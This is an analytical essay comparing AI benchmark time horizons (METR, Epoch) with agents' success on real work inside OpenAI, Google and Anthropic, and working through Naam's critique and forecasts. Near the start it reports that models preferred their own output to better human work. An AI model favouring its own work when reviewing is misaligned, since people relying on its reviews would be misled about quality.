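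*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports November results for six models. None met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for replacing human reviewers with AI.

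Epoch's standard is high, since a task fails if the work misses a single criterion. People probably miss such a standard quite often on a first attempt, given that METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had once accepted. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that work that falls short can still be a useful draft, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes.

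Epoch had also removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. The finding that no model passed any task therefore excludes one that AI could already do well enough for practical use.

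## Does the time-horizon trend hold on real work?

Epoch's grades measure how good AI work is now. Learning whether it improves as fast as benchmark results do requires measuring the same kind of work at several points in time. The earliest such comparisons used other benchmarks.

### Other benchmarks

Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using its annotators' time estimates instead of baseliners' times. The time horizon doubled about every 70 days, three times as fast as on METR's own tasks.

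The time labels probably exaggerate this speed. METR's contractor timings suggest that the annotators underestimated how long the short issues take, but not the long ones. The labeled gap between short and long issues is therefore too wide, and a model that progresses from one to the other appears to double its time horizon more times than it does.

If an analyst counts the short issues as eight minutes and the long ones as two hours, the long issues are 15 times as long, a difference of 3.9 doublings. But the contractors' times for the short issues have a geometric mean of 33 minutes, and the long ones took about two and a half hours, which is only 4.5 times as long, or 2.2 doublings. By this rough calculation, the same progress would give a doubling time of about 125 days instead of 70. Six timings are too few to correct the trend, but they make the 70-day figure poor evidence that progress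 is faster on real issues.

In July 2025 METR applied its time-horizon method to benchmarks from other fields. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, Kwa (METR, 2026) writes that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, where a model works from images of the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. They were shorter in part because the models perceived the images poorly. If the rates stay equal, visual computer use will trail by 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or three to four years at seven months per doubling.

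Self-driving improved more slowly than the other fields. It also has more of METR's messiness factors than most benchmarks do, since traffic keeps changing regardless of what the car does and a single mistake can be irreversible. This fits the worry that AI improves more slowly on messy work, but one field with its own engineering problems isn't enough to settle the question.

Some sets of tasks don't fit the method at all. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of freelance software jobs with known prices. OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, even though price should be a decent guide to the hours a job takes. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

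### METR's update of November 2026

Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. These models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay about METR's January update, had already put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending. The slowdown had not appeared on METR's checkable tasks by November 2026.

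The update also covers work that requires judgement. In one task, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers score the design. In another, models score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Press accounts of the evaluation designs conflict. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But it also quotes METR's rating of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

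METR describes clear improvement from a low starting point, but the ratings have no scale in hours, so they don't give a rate that can be compared with 3.6 months. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### Why clean tasks might improve faster

There is good reason to expect different rates. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. This works most easily when a program can check each answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. It is much harder to use for a skill like choosing a research direction, where the result may take months to appear and people may disagree about whether it was good. The tasks in METR's automatically scored suite are the kind this training suits best.

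Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated, which seems to coincide with when reasoning models arrived in 2024. Developers train these models heavily with reinforcement learning. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify, and would like to add benchmarks from outside programming and mathematics to find out.

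The timing supports the explanation, but there is little evidence that the gap between clean and messy work is growing. METR's 2025 ratings showed similar gains on cleaner and slightly messier tasks over a period that included the first reasoning models. Maintainers' acceptance of AI patches rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference could be due to chance. Neither result covers the models of late 2026 or the very messy work for which the argument is most plausible.

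### What agents finish inside OpenAI

Companies that build agents can observe them on work nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often agents finish tasks delegated by its researchers without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

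| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March. At face value, this means the task length at which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months, which is fast progress on real work.

Unlike METR's method, OpenAI's estimates both the human time for a task and the agents' success. It also covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, and those choices may have changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would make progress look faster than it was. Or they may have given better agents harder work, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI says its figures do not isolate changes in capability.

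Success varied widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). In METR's formula, with a slope like o3's, a drop that large corresponds to tasks becoming about 17 times as long.

Checkability alone does not explain this pattern, because a program can test inference code for correct output and speed, while watching a training run takes some judgement about what counts as a problem. The monitoring tasks may have been shorter or more routine. Whatever the cause, a company's average success rate depends heavily on its mix of work, so it can rise without any change in the agents if staff delegate more monitoring.

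OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Judging by the November figures, an agent that can do some tasks of several days can still fail, without help, at most of those that take between half a day and a day.

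### Google and Anthropic

Google's figures, from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, appear to be similar to OpenAI's. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam uses both companies' data to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He finds that a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times his estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and that people remain involved even though AI is automating some components.

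By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The Rundown AI also reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Both numbers suggest rapid change, but neither gives a time horizon comparable with the others.

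### Naam's case against the trend

Naam argues that charts such as METR's badly mislead people about what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. For matching models, he finds that the benchmark's 80% horizon is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, are 111 and 114 times those internal figures. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

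He blames the limits of offline tests, which favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong. METR says much the same about its own suite, so the dispute is mainly about how large the gap is and whether it grows.

Naam's ratios use benchmark horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The ratios depend on how that score is converted into a time horizon. METR's measured horizons of up to 27 hours are for 50% success. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, as they were in 2025, the longest would be around five to seven hours. The ratio of 33 implies a benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours, which is within that range. The 26.7 hours behind the ratio of 133 looks too high for an 80% horizon. That larger ratio also compares the estimated frontier horizon with results from whatever models the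 two companies' staff were using, so the matched ratios are the better guide.

ErnestScribbler found that errors in METR's human completion times could shift time horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is too small to explain a 33-fold gap. Two other differences could explain much more of it.

Some delegated tasks may be impossible, for instance because the agent lacks access to something it needs. Suppose that 15% of tasks are impossible, regardless of their length. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones. With a slope like o3's, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, but the 50% horizon only 1.5 times shorter. If 20% of tasks were impossible, no agent could have an 80% horizon.

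The other difference is how well the person doing the task knows the code. METR times outsiders, while an estimate of how long a task takes an OpenAI researcher presumably assumes someone familiar with it. If outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long, as in METR's internal trial, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 12 minutes would count as 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's scale.

Together, these two effects could account for the whole 33-fold gap. Even if they do, Naam would still be right that a benchmark horizon of several hours is far too optimistic for an employer who wants to know how much of its own staff's work an agent can take over, including tasks that turn out to be badly specified.

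### Is the gap widening?

OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. METR's formula has two parameters, so the two success rates for each month are enough to draw a curve, if each band stands for its geometric midpoint (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours). The results are:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

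The October horizon at 80% success is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio, and his claim of slow growth also holds at that level. But at 50% success, which METR uses for its headline figures, the internal horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, compared with the 3.8-fold growth that a doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced. The gap widened at both success levels, but much less at 50% than at 80%.

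The 80% row is also sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those measured. If the October rate for the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would barely change. The impossible tasks also hold down the 80% horizon even as agents get better at everything else, so slow growth at 80% may partly reflect how researchers specify their requests. The change in what researchers delegate affects both rows.

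Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes on METR's tasks, which is another reason to be cautious about short horizons. If the same is true inside companies, going from 12 minutes to 30 would take little extra ability, and the 33-fold gap would overstate the difference in ability. But an 80% horizon in that range should then grow quickly as models improve. It apparently did not, which either supports Naam's view or suggests that something other than length determines which of these tasks fail.

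### What a gap does to a forecast

A constant gap between the benchmark and real work delays a forecast much less than slower doubling does, as in Kwa and colleagues' example of o1. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings (2⁵ = 32), so at 3.6 months per doubling, real work would trail the benchmark by 18 months. For Google's 41-fold gap, the delay would be 19 months.

The table shows how long agents would take to reach an 80% horizon of one working month (167 hours), starting from the figures implied by Naam's comparison with OpenAI.

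| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Time to reach one month |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6 hours (benchmark) | 3.6 months | 1.4 years |
| 12 minutes (internal) | 3.6 months | 2.9 years |
| 12 minutes (internal) | 7.2 months | 5.8 years |
| 12 minutes (internal) | 19 months | 15 years |

A doubling time twice as long adds almost three years here, more than the whole 33-fold gap does, though the gap is better measured. The internal doubling times are based on seven months of estimates from one company, whose researchers were changing what they asked agents to do. These estimates fit with real work following the benchmark trend at a moderate distance, but also with highly reliable performance falling years further behind.
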